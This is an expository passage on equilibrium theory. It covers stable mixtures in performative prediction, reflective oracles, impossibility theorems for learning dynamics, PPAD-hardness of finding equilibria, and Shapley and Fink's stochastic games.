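The mixture can never be exactly stable. Let q be the share of patients whose prediction is above 1/2. The best single prediction for the resulting data has a loss of q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only if q = 1/2. The mixture's own loss is at least 1/4, and more if q is positive, so the two losses are never equal. If the doctors instead tossed a coin to decide whether to treat patients whose predicted risk is exactly 1/2, half of those patients would fall ill, and the single prediction 1/2 would be exactly stable.

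### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that stable mixtures also exist in settings more complex than the hospital example. A mixture of models is nearly stable if no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Their theorem makes no assumption about how people react to predictions, so it does not require continuity. Continuity can fail in practice, as in Wisconsin, where schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

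The proof uses algorithms that choose a new model in every round. After T rounds, such an algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. For a no-regret algorithm, the regret per round tends to zero even if an opponent picks the data in response to each model. The proof then mixes all T models with equal probability. Apart from sampling noise, which averages out, the mixture's loss is the algorithm's average loss, and any other model's loss on the mixture's data is that model's average loss over the rounds. So no other model's loss on that data can be lower than the mixture's by more than the regret per round.

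Retraining on all past data, not just the latest, is a no-regret algorithm if the loss curves upwards as the squared error does. In the hospital, each new prediction is then the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 1/2, the predictions are

1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, ...

Half of them equal 1/2, and the others approach 1/2 from above. The algorithm therefore finds mixtures like the earlier one without being given the threshold.

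*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a direct existence proof with Sion's minimax theorem. The proof uses a game in which one player chooses a mixture μ and a critic chooses a single model θ′. The critic's payoff is the mixture's loss minus the loss of θ′, both on the data that the mixture produces. If the critic had to choose first, the other player could also choose θ′ and hold the payoff to 0. The payoff is linear in μ, and it is concave in θ′ if the loss is convex, so the minimax theorem implies that the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. Therefore, for every ε > 0, some mixture keeps the critic's payoff below ε, whichever model the critic chooses.

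If the loss is not convex, the proof fails and the result can fail too. Suppose the data point z always equals the deployed model θ, which lies in [0, 1], and the loss of a model θ′ is 1 − (z − θ′)². Every mixture has a loss of 1 on its own data. The critic gains the average of θ² by choosing 0 and the average of (1 − θ)² by choosing 1. These gains sum to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4, and no mixture is even approximately stable. Mixed strategies avoid this problem in finite games such as matching pennies because the opponent must choose without seeing the coin, whereas here the data depend on which model was drawn.

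Mixtures include the older theory as a special case. Farina and Perdomo prove that if ρ is at most 1, one can replace a mixture that meets a slightly stronger condition with the average of its models, a single model that is at least as close to stability. This result does not apply to the hospital, which has no finite ρ. Averaging its two models gives 1/2 + e/2, a prediction that gets everyone treated, so its loss is more than 1/4 above the best possible.

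Stability concerns a model's accuracy, and an accurate model can still be a bad one to use. The hospital's nearly stable mixture leaves half of the patients ill, while a model that gives everyone a risk of 1 is wrong about every patient but keeps them all well. Even judged only on accuracy, a stable forecast can be poor. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. Then every forecast is accurate on average, but a forecast of 1/2 has the largest squared error, while forecasts of 0 and 1 are never wrong. Randomised forecasts that match the outcomes on average always exist, and a forecaster can find them efficiently, but Perdomo proved that, in general, they may explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

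### Reflective oracles

Programs that predict other programs have the same problem as the hospital. If a program is given a prediction of its own output, either 0 or 1, and returns the opposite, neither prediction is consistent. Simulation doesn't solve this, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with an idealised device, an oracle, that any program can call. A call names a program M, which may itself call the oracle, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The oracle answers whether M returns 1 with probability above p:

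- If the probability is above p, the answer is 1.
- If it is below p, the answer is 0.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

An oracle that satisfies these conditions for all programs that are certain to return 0 or 1 is reflective.

Let M be the program that asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, then 1 − x is above 1/2 and the oracle would have to answer 1 for certain. If x is above 1/2, it would have to answer 0 for certain. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle and M each return 1 with probability 1/2.

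The random answer in the case of equality plays the same role as the doctors' coin toss for patients at exactly 1/2. It fills the gap where a map jumps, and the filled-in values are valid answers because the definition allows them. If the oracle had to report the exact probability, the definition would not allow such values. A program that returns 1 when its reported probability of returning 1 is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise, would make every report false, just as the hospital's patients do.

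It remains to show that one oracle can satisfy the conditions for all programs at once. The proof looks for two lists of numbers in [0, 1]. One list gives, for every pair (M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other gives a value v(M) for every program M, which should turn out to be the probability that M returns 1. (A "program" here includes the current contents of its memory, so a program that has run for one step counts as another program.) A correspondence F assigns to each pair of lists all the pairs that satisfy these rules:

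1. The new oracle probability for (M, p) is 1 if v(M) > p, 0 if v(M) < p, and anything in [0, 1] if v(M) = p.
2. If M has stopped, its new value is 1 if it returned 1 and 0 if it returned 0. If it returned something else, any value will do.
3. If M's next step is an ordinary one that leads to the program N, its new value is v(N).
4. If M's next step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, its new value is the average of the values of the two programs that can follow, weighted by their probabilities.

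The lists are infinitely long, so the proof uses the version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite dimensions. The set of all pairs of lists is convex, and it is compact when convergence is measured entry by entry. Each entry of a new list is either a fixed number or free to take any value in [0, 1], so the images under F are non-empty and convex. To show that F has a closed graph, suppose that v(M) > p in the limit. Then v(M) > p from some point on in the sequence, so the oracle's probability is 1 from that point on and therefore in the limit. The other rules involve only a few entries at a time and carry over to the limit directly.

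The theorem gives a fixed point of F, and this fixed point is a reflective oracle. Induction on the number of steps T shows that v(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0 within T steps. If M is certain to return 0 or 1, both bounds converge to the probability that M returns 1 as T grows, so v(M) equals that probability. The first rule is then exactly the condition in the definition of a reflective oracle.

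Programs that make their decisions with such an oracle play Nash equilibria. Suppose a player has two options, 0 and 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The player's program constructs an auxiliary program that returns 1 with probability

(payoff of option 1 − payoff of option 0 + 1)/2,

asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2, and uses the answer as its move. The probability is above 1/2 exactly when option 1 is better. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and heads as option 1, the first player's auxiliary program returns 1 with the probability q that the second player chooses heads. The second player's returns 1 with probability 1 − p, where p is the first player's probability of heads. The only consistent answers are coin tosses for both players. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' moves form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers these questions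 according to the definition. The randomness of the mixed strategies comes from the oracle, so the players' programs need no coins of their own.

Fallenstein and colleagues also construct a finite game whose equilibria provide the oracle's answers to a finite list of questions, provided that the questions are about programs that call the oracle only a limited number of times, and only with questions on the list. The game has one player for each question. A program that calls the oracle twice with the same question needs two independent answers, so the game also has copies of these players, with payoffs that force each copy to use the same probability as the original. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't need infinite-dimensional spaces.

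Kakutani's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but does not, in general, provide a way to compute it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to obtain limit-computable strategies. A program can approximate these strategies with a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, though we may never know how close the current guess is. Some of these strategies converge to an epsilon-equilibrium even when the players do not know which game they are playing.

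## Finding an equilibrium that is known to exist

A proof that an equilibrium exists does not show whether the players or the system will ever reach it, or whether a computer can find it in a reasonable time. These questions can have different answers. For example, the resting distribution (1/2, 1/2) of a Markov chain that switches between two states every day is easy to find, but the chain never reaches it from any other starting distribution.

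### Updating that never settles

It sometimes helps to take smaller steps by replacing f(x) with the average of x and f(x). This leaves the fixed points unchanged, because (x + f(x))/2 = x exactly when f(x) = x. For the switching chain, the averaged map gives 1/2 after one step. In the town with the bridge and the tunnel, where f(x) = 1 − x², averaging means that only half of the drivers reconsider their route each day. Starting from 0.6, the share then moves to 0.62, 0.6178 and 0.6181, and the swings, which widened without averaging, die out near 0.618.

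Nash's 1951 map resists this remedy. In matching pennies, let the players choose heads with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b, where a and b are small, and suppose b is positive. Heads then gives the first player 2b, and their current payoff, 4ab, is negligible. The gain of heads is therefore about 2b, and the map changes the first player's probability of heads to about

(1/2 + a + 2b)/(1 + 2b) ≈ 1/2 + a + b.

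A negative b leads to the same formula. The second player wants the coins to differ, so the sign is reversed for them. To a close approximation, the new deviations are

a′ = a + b, b′ = b − a.

Since (a + b)² + (b − a)² = 2(a² + b²), each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about √2 and rotates the profile around it by 45 degrees.

| Step | First player: heads | Second player: heads | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) |
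|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5100 | 0.5000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.5100 | 0.4902 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.4808 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.4815 | 0.4808 | 0.027 |

If the players move only a fraction h of the way each time, the factor is √(1 + h²), which is 1.005 for h = 0.1. The factor is above 1 for every positive h, so a profile near the equilibrium still moves away from it.

The result changes if the strategies move continuously. Suppose the probability x(a) of each pure strategy a grows at the rate g(a) − x(a)G, which is the direction of Nash's map. In matching pennies, the profile then spirals slowly inwards to the equilibrium. This rule is called the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, where a dynamic is any rule by which strategies change over time. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that it can cycle in some games, and that in seventy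 years nobody has found a dynamic that is easy to compute and leads to an equilibrium in every game.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

If a game has a single equilibrium, the players could simply move straight towards it. But they would have to know where it is, and that depends on everybody's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied what players can achieve without this knowledge. In an uncoupled dynamic, each player's change of strategy depends only on the current profile and on that player's own payoff function. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

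- Time is continuous, and each player's rate of change is a continuously differentiable function of the profile.
- Every game in the family under study has exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- The equilibrium is a rest point, and nearby profiles approach it exponentially fast. (Formally, the matrix of slopes of the rates of change has only eigenvalues with negative real parts there.)

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that for some families of games, no uncoupled dynamic of this kind leads to the equilibrium in every game of the family. Such a family can consist entirely of games whose payoffs lie within an arbitrarily small distance of those of one game.

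That game can be one that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players stand in a ring, and each wants to choose a different side of the coin from the next player. Player 1 gets a₁ for heads when player 2 plays tails, 1 for tails when player 2 plays heads, and nothing if they match. Player 2 plays against player 3 in the same way with the number a₂, and player 3 against player 1 with a₃. All three numbers are close to 1. In the only equilibrium every player mixes, so player 3 must be indifferent between heads and tails. If x₁ is player 1's probability of heads, this means a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, so

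x₁ = a₃/(a₃ + 1).

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 does not know.

Suppose an uncoupled dynamic works for all these games. If all three numbers are 1, the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). For any y close to 1/2, changing only a₃ to y/(1 − y) moves the equilibrium to (y, 1/2, 1/2), where player 1 must be at rest. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 must also be at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game. So when the other two players are at 1/2, player 1 does not move from y back toward 1/2. The same is true of each of the other players.

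The diagonal entries in the matrix of slopes measure how each player's rate of change reacts to that player's own probability. All three are 0, and the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues sum to 0 and can't all have negative real parts. This contradicts the third assumption.

The theorem holds however clever the players are, because it does not assume that they try to improve their payoffs. It does depend on the family of games. Some uncoupled dynamics converge to Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own. Other uncoupled dynamics lead to correlated equilibria in every finite game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law under which coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic.

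In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, the same two economists find another way out by letting players in a repeated game experiment at random and remember recent periods. If the game has a pure equilibrium, remembering two periods is enough. Under one suitable rule, players repeat their action if nobody changed action between the last two periods and their own action was a best response. Otherwise they pick an action at random. Once they have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. From any other history they have a positive chance of reaching this point within a few periods, so they eventually will. This is an exhaustive search, though, and with ten players who have two actions each and one pure equilibrium, it takes on the order of a million periods. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that remembering one period is not enough for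 pure equilibria, and that no uncoupled rule with a finite memory makes the players' probabilities converge to an equilibrium in every game.

### Equilibria that form a loop

Even players who know all the payoffs face an obstacle in some games. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, use this game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

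| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria, which can be arranged in a circle: Top–Left, Top–Right, Centre–Right, Centre–Middle, Bottom–Middle and Bottom–Left. Each differs from the next in only one player's strategy. That player is indifferent between the two strategies, and the other player's strategy is a best response to both. Every mixture of the two is therefore also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

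Suppose that a continuous rule leaves every equilibrium in place and, after N steps, carries every profile into a thin ring around the loop of equilibria. A rubber band laid along the loop can shrink to a point within the set of all profiles, because that set is convex. Applying N steps of the rule to each stage of this shrinking gives another continuous shrinking, because the rule is continuous. The new shrinking still starts at the loop, because the rule does not move equilibria, but now every stage lies inside the ring. This is impossible, because a band that goes once around the ring cannot shrink to a point without leaving it, so no such rule exists.

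The theorem by Milionis and colleagues covers deterministic dynamics without memory. It uses a strict notion of convergence, which requires the chain recurrent profiles to be exactly the equilibria. A profile is chain recurrent if the dynamic can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small pushes along the way. The theorem shows that no such dynamic meets this requirement in this game. The journal version, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), presents the failure of the dynamics in Nash's proof as a special case.

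Biggar and colleagues stress that a weaker demand, that every starting point leads to an equilibrium, is easy to meet. It is enough to choose one equilibrium, say Top–Left, and have every profile move straight towards it at a speed equal to the total amount the players could gain by switching. Each profile then stops when it reaches an equilibrium. The loop as a whole is still not stable, because a profile right next to Centre–Middle moves away and travels to the other side. The game is also degenerate, which for two players means that some mixture of k pure strategies has more than k pure best responses. Here Top alone has two, Left and Right. Almost all games are nondegenerate and have finitely many equilibria, and in those the straight-line dynamic meets the strict definition too.

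The same obstacle applies to approximate equilibria. The epsilon-equilibria of the loop game form a thickened loop, and with payoffs between 0 and 1 the argument works for epsilon up to about 0.09. Changing the payoffs slightly breaks up the loop of exact equilibria but not the thickened loop. So for a region of games, including nondegenerate ones, no dynamic has exactly the epsilon-equilibria as its chain recurrent profiles.

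### Local equilibria in games that are not concave

If payoffs are not concave, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and people who train competing systems often look for a first-order equilibrium instead. This is a profile at which no player can gain, to first order, by changing their action slightly. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists if each player's set of actions is compact and convex and the gradients of the payoffs are continuous. The proof uses a map that moves each player's action a step along the gradient of their own payoff, then to the nearest allowed point. This map is continuous and sends the set of profiles to itself, and its fixed points are exactly the first-order equilibria.

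Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found the loop again in this setting. Two players each choose three numbers between 0 and 1. Let

φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂.

Player 1 gets φ(x) + |x − y|²/2 and player 2 gets the negative of this, so player 2 always wants y = x. When y = x, the slopes of player 1's payoff in the three numbers are

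x₂ − x₃, x₁ + x₃ − 1 and x₂ − x₁.

At x = (t, 0, 0), they are 0, t − 1 and −t. Player 1 would like to lower the second and third numbers, but these are already 0, so every such point is a first-order equilibrium. The same happens along five other edges of the cube. Together the six edges form the loop

(0,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) → (0,1,1) → (0,0,1) → (0,0,0),

and the only other first-order equilibrium is the centre of the cube, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). (A first-order equilibrium can be a poor substitute for a Nash equilibrium. At x = y = (0,0,0), player 1 gets 0 but would get 1.5 by jumping to (1,1,1).)

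The rubber band argument then proves that no continuous, deterministic method can leave every first-order equilibrium in place and also draw all starting points uniformly to the set of them. This rules out a general guarantee of stable convergence for gradient methods with fixed or changing step sizes, and for versions with momentum, which also use their recent direction. The result does not cover methods that move at random, jump, head for one selected equilibrium or keep moving along the loop. It also allows convergence without stability. For example, gradient ascent on φ alone leaves the centre in place, but some starting points arbitrarily close to it move away.

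Quadratic payoffs are the simplest with this problem. If the payoff of a zero-sum game on a box is linear, the first-order equilibria form a product of faces of the box, so the set they form has no hole. Soleymani and colleagues also show that the obstacle remains for approximate equilibria and for all quadratic games close enough to theirs.

### Following a path

We can compute the equilibrium instead of relying on the players to find it. In one dimension this is easy. A computer checks the sign of f(x) − x at the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half where the sign changes, and repeats. Twenty evaluations narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original length.

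In a triangle, we can't tell from a single evaluation which half to discard. Instead, we can follow the path given by Sperner's lemma through the doors between small triangles. It always ends in a triangle with all three colours, but it may be long. A grid with t = 1,000,000 has 10¹² small triangles, and the path could pass through a large share of them. Each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the number of small triangles by 100, and each extra dimension multiplies the number of pieces by t.

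In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems with this structure, called PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". Its model problem, End-of-Line, can be described with an enormous number of rooms, each with at most one entrance and at most one exit. A short program gives the previous and next rooms for any room we name. We know one room with an exit but no entrance, and we have to find another room that has only an entrance or only an exit. Such a room must exist because there are finitely many rooms, so the path from the known room has to end. A problem belongs to PPAD if we can quickly translate it into End-of-Line.

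The Sperner walk fits this description because each door has a direction. Go through doors only with colour 1 on your left and colour 2 on your right. If the third corner of the new room has colour 1 or 2, the room has exactly one other door, and when you leave through it, colour 1 is again on your left. So a program that looks only at a room's three corners can find the previous and the next room. (If the border has several doors, we can add an outer strip of triangles, coloured only 1 and 2, that leaves a single door.)

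Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD, with a qualification about exactness discussed below, because Nash's map turns it into a fixed-point problem. More surprisingly, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse, that every problem in PPAD can be translated into finding a Nash equilibrium. A problem in PPAD with this property is called PPAD-complete, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

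The proof makes players do arithmetic. Suppose player X plays 1 with probability x, and we want player Z to play 1 with probability z = x/2. We add a referee, W, who bets on X or on Z:

- A bet on X pays W 1/2 if X plays 1, so it is worth x/2.
- A bet on Z pays W 1 if Z plays 1, so it is worth z.
- Z gets 1 for playing 1 when W bets on X, and 1 for playing 0 when W bets on Z.

If z were above x/2, W would always bet on Z, and Z would respond by always playing 0, so z would be 0, a contradiction. If z were below x/2, W would always bet on X, and Z would always play 1, so z would be 1, again a contradiction. So z = x/2 in every equilibrium. If a bet on X instead pays when two players X and Y both play 1, then z = xy. Similar groups of players can compute sums and differences.

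We can connect such groups so that the players compute a map f and feed the result back in, which makes their equilibrium probabilities a fixed point of f. Comparing two numbers is difficult because a best response jumps at a tie, so the proof averages f over many nearby points. Finally, a few players take over the decisions of all the others, and a side game makes each of these few give equal weight to all the players it represents. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that two players are enough.

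Finding an equilibrium is unusual among hard problems because a solution always exists. Questions about equilibria whose answer may be no are harder still. For example, deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Two-player zero-sum games are easier, and linear programming solves them quickly even when they have many strategies.

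### Does the hardness still hold?

Nobody has proved that PPAD contains problems outside P, the class of problems that computers can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. PPAD-completeness is therefore only evidence that a problem is hard. The evidence is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem.

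Papers on equilibria from October and November 2026 still treat PPAD-complete problems as hard. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 open problems, several of them in the theory of computation, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of them bring us closer to settling P versus NP.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, on n variables takes at least 2^(δn) time for some fixed δ > 0. The disproof does not make PPAD problems easy, because an algorithm can be faster than every such exponential and still be much slower than polynomial.

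It may matter for rough approximations, however. The main evidence that finding even a crude epsilon-equilibrium of a large two-player game takes more than polynomial time relies on a separate assumption, "ETH-for-PPAD". *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states this assumption as the claim that solving End-of-Line with a description of length M takes roughly 2^M time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. We can write End-of-Line as a 3-SAT puzzle of about the same length, so a sufficiently fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also refute this assumption, but one only slightly faster than exponential would not.

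### Dynamics that are hard to compute

The hardness of finding equilibria also limits the straight-line dynamic, because the players must know which equilibrium they are aiming at to take even one step. Biggar and colleagues make this precise with a fast method for finding any equilibrium that lies on a given line. A single direction of the dynamic gives a line that contains an equilibrium, which the method can then find. So a fast way to compute the dynamic for all games would imply P = PPAD.

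They conjecture that the same is true of every dynamic that leads to an equilibrium in all games. The conjecture is stronger than the hardness of finding equilibria, because it allows the dynamic exponentially many steps and requires only that each step be quick to compute. They have proved it in part, for dynamics with a quickly computable number that falls at every step until the players reach an equilibrium. If such a dynamic worked in all games, finding an equilibrium would also be a local search problem, like walking downhill until no neighbouring point is lower, and two classes of problems that most experts believe to be different would be the same.

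A proof of the whole conjecture would probably need new methods. The usual approach would query the supposed dynamic at some profiles and compute an equilibrium from the results. This can fail because, at the queried profiles, the dynamic can take tiny steps in the direction of Nash's map, which can be computed without it, and move toward an equilibrium only at other profiles.

### Nearly fixed and near a fixed point

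The Sperner walk ends at a three-coloured triangle, and the map f moves the points in it only slightly. Suppose that moving x by a distance d changes f(x) by at most Ld, where distance is the largest change in any coordinate. Then f changes each coordinate of a point in the three-coloured triangle by at most 2(L + 1)/t. For the map that rotates the whole triangle, L = 1, so a grid with t = 100 gives a point whose coordinates change by at most 0.04.

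A point that a map moves only slightly can be far from every fixed point. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis illustrated this in 2010 with the map f(x) = (1 − e)x on [0, 1], where e is a tiny positive number. The map moves the point 1 by only e, but its only fixed point is 0, at the other end of the interval.

The same happens in games. If one option gives 1 and another gives 1 − e, always choosing the worse one is an epsilon-equilibrium for epsilon = e, although a player in an exact equilibrium never chooses it. The difference e appears in the payoffs here, but a game can also have such a difference without it appearing there. The players who multiply can square a number, and ten squarings turn 1/2 into 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. Suppose the last of them plays 1 with this probability, and an added player gets 1 for option A when the last one plays 1 and always 0 for option B. In every exact equilibrium,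 the added player chooses A. The expected payoff of B is only 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ lower, so they could always choose B in an epsilon-equilibrium for an epsilon with more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. About forty players with two options each are enough to build this game.

An approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, is good enough if all we need is that no player has a noticeable reason to switch strategies, but it may mislead us if we want to predict what players do in an exact equilibrium.

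Exact answers can have no finite decimal or fractional form. In Nash's 1951 paper, the example of an application is a simplified poker game for three players, with a deck of high and low cards. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability

(21 − √321)/10 ≈ 0.308,

which is a solution of 5α² − 21α + 6 = 0. A computer can print as many digits as we like, or the equation, but never the whole number.

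Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Once we know which pure strategies each player uses, requiring each player to be indifferent among them gives linear equations in the other player's probabilities. With three players, the equations are no longer linear, because each player's payoffs contain products of the other two players' probabilities.

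The problem of finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD. With three or more players, finding an epsilon-equilibrium is still in PPAD, but finding an exact equilibrium belongs to a different class, FIXP. FIXP consists of the problems of finding exact fixed points of continuous maps built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites the main result by Etessami and Yannakakis, that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete.

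### Stable models when predictions matter more

The map (1 − e)x is a mixture that gives weight 1 − e to leaving x unchanged and weight e to sending it to 0. Anagnostides and colleagues use the same trick to determine how hard it is to find a performatively stable model, one that remains the best for the data it produces. Banach's theorem guarantees that retraining converges when ρ, which measures how strongly predictions change the data, is below 1. Convergence can be slower the closer ρ is to 1, and at ρ = 0.999 it may take about 700 rounds of retraining to halve the distance to the stable model. At ρ = 1 retraining can fail to converge. For example, if the outcome is always the negative of the prediction, each round only flips the prediction's sign.

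Let T be any continuous self-map whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose a movement of size d changes its value by at most Ld. Choose a small number λ and let the data respond to a model x with the value

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

With a squared loss, the best model for these data is g(x) itself, so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of T. When x moves by a distance d, g(x) moves by at most (1 − λ + λL)d, so ρ is at most 1 + λL, which we can bring as close to 1 as we like by making λ small. But a smaller λ requires more accuracy. Retraining moves a model x by λ times as much as T does, so to find a point that T moves by less than 0.01, we have to find a model that retraining moves by less than 0.01λ.

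A model is ε-stable if no other model is better by more than ε on the data that the first model produces. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an ε-stable model is PPAD-complete even if ρ is at most about 1 + 68ε, the loss is the squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. For ε = 0.001, that bound on ρ is about 1.07. The same paper also proves, without any unproven assumption, that an algorithm that learns about the data only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

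The problem becomes easy again when ρ is very close to 1. If ρ exceeds 1 by no more than ε, one of their algorithms finds a model with error on the order of ε^(1/4), in time polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy. Adding a penalty for large parameters increases the curvature of the loss and can push ρ below 1, but it changes the problem and may remove the stable models we wanted to find.

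A no-regret algorithm easily finds a nearly stable mixture of models for any ρ. Farina and Perdomo average the models in the mixture to get a single model, which works for ρ up to 1. For larger ρ, averaging cannot work in general unless P = PPAD, because finding a single stable model is then hard.

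## Games played over many periods

In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the state in which they will play the next period. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, gives the example of climate policy. Cutting emissions costs a country money now but lowers the chance of lasting damage to the climate, and each country's best choice depends on what the others do.

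In the basic model, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, there are finitely many states and actions. Each period has four steps:

1. All players see the current state.
2. They choose their actions at the same time.
3. Each player receives a payoff that depends on the state and the actions.
4. Chance picks the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the actions.

The game goes on forever, and a discount factor d, at least 0 and below 1, makes later payoffs count less. A player who receives g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on values them at

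(1 − d)(g₁ + d·g₂ + d²·g₃ + ...).

The factor 1 − d makes the weights sum to 1, so a payoff of 1 in every period is worth exactly 1.

A player's strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary strategy assigns a fixed mixture of actions to each state, regardless of what happened before. The set of stationary strategy profiles is a product of simplices, one for each player in each state, so it is compact and convex. Proving that an equilibrium exists in this set is a stronger result than proving that one exists among all strategies, provided that no player can gain by switching to a strategy that depends on the past.

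### Two players with opposite interests

Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, solves a small game that we can picture as a snowball fight. A runner wants to reach safety, and a hunter has one snowball. The table shows the runner's payoffs, and the hunter's are their negatives.

| | Hunter waits | Hunter throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner hides** | 0, and the game goes on | 1 forever |
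| **Runner runs** | 1 forever | 0 forever |

Let v be the value of the game to the runner while it is still going on. If the runner hides and the hunter waits, the runner gets 0 now and faces the same game next period, which is worth dv today. Putting dv in that cell turns the endless game into an ordinary one with the payoffs dv, 1, 1 and 0. The runner's optimal strategy hides with the probability p that gives the same payoff against both of the hunter's actions. This means p·dv + (1 − p) = p, so p = 1/(2 − dv), and the value of the one-period game is also 1/(2 − dv). The value v must therefore be a fixed point of the map

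f(v) = 1/(2 − dv).

For d = 0.75 the fixed point is 2/3. Starting from 0, repeated updating gives 0.5, 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661, which approach it.

Shapley's proof does the same for all states at once. Take any list of numbers v(s), one for each state s. In state s, let the players play a one-period game in which each combination of actions pays

(1 − d) × (the payoff now) + d × (the expected v of the next state).

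This game has a value by the minimax theorem, and that value is the new v(s). If two lists differ by at most c in every state, the payoffs in the two one-period games differ by at most dc. The values of the two games also differ by at most dc, because a player who keeps the strategy that is optimal in one game gets at most dc less in the other. The update is therefore a contraction with factor d, so it has exactly one fixed point by Banach's theorem, and repeated updating converges to it from any starting list.

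The fixed point v gives the values of the long game. Suppose the first player uses an optimal strategy of the one-period game in every state. Whatever the second player does, the first period's payoff and the value of the next state together are worth at least v(s) on average. Repeating this argument for n periods shows that the payoffs so far plus dⁿ times the value of the state reached are worth at least v(s) on average. The last term vanishes as n grows, so the first player can guarantee v(s), even against an opponent who remembers all past play. By the same argument, the second player can hold the first to v(s), so both players have stationary optimal strategies.

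The contraction relies on a zero-sum game having only one value, which changes by no more than the largest change in its payoffs. Other games, such as the one about the two people's outing, may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so "the new value of the state" is not well defined. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can also remove an equilibrium.

### Any number of players

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, therefore uses a contraction for only one player at a time and Kakutani's theorem for the game as a whole. Fix the other players' stationary strategies. The remaining player then faces a decision problem without opponents, and v(s), the most the player can get from state s, satisfies

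v(s) = the maximum, over the player's actions in s, of (1 − d) × (the expected payoff now) + d × (the expected v of the next state).

The right-hand side is again a contraction with factor d, so the numbers v(s) exist and are unique. Fink defines a best response as a stationary strategy that attains this maximum in every state.

This definition is what makes the set of best responses convex. In an ordinary finite game, payoffs are linear in the player's own probabilities, but here they are not. Suppose a worker earns 1 a day and can either keep this job forever or move to another town, earning 1 on the day of the move. The other town has two permanent jobs, which pay 1 and 0 a day. If the worker moves with probability a and would take the better job there with probability b, the payoff from home is

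1 − d·a(1 − b).

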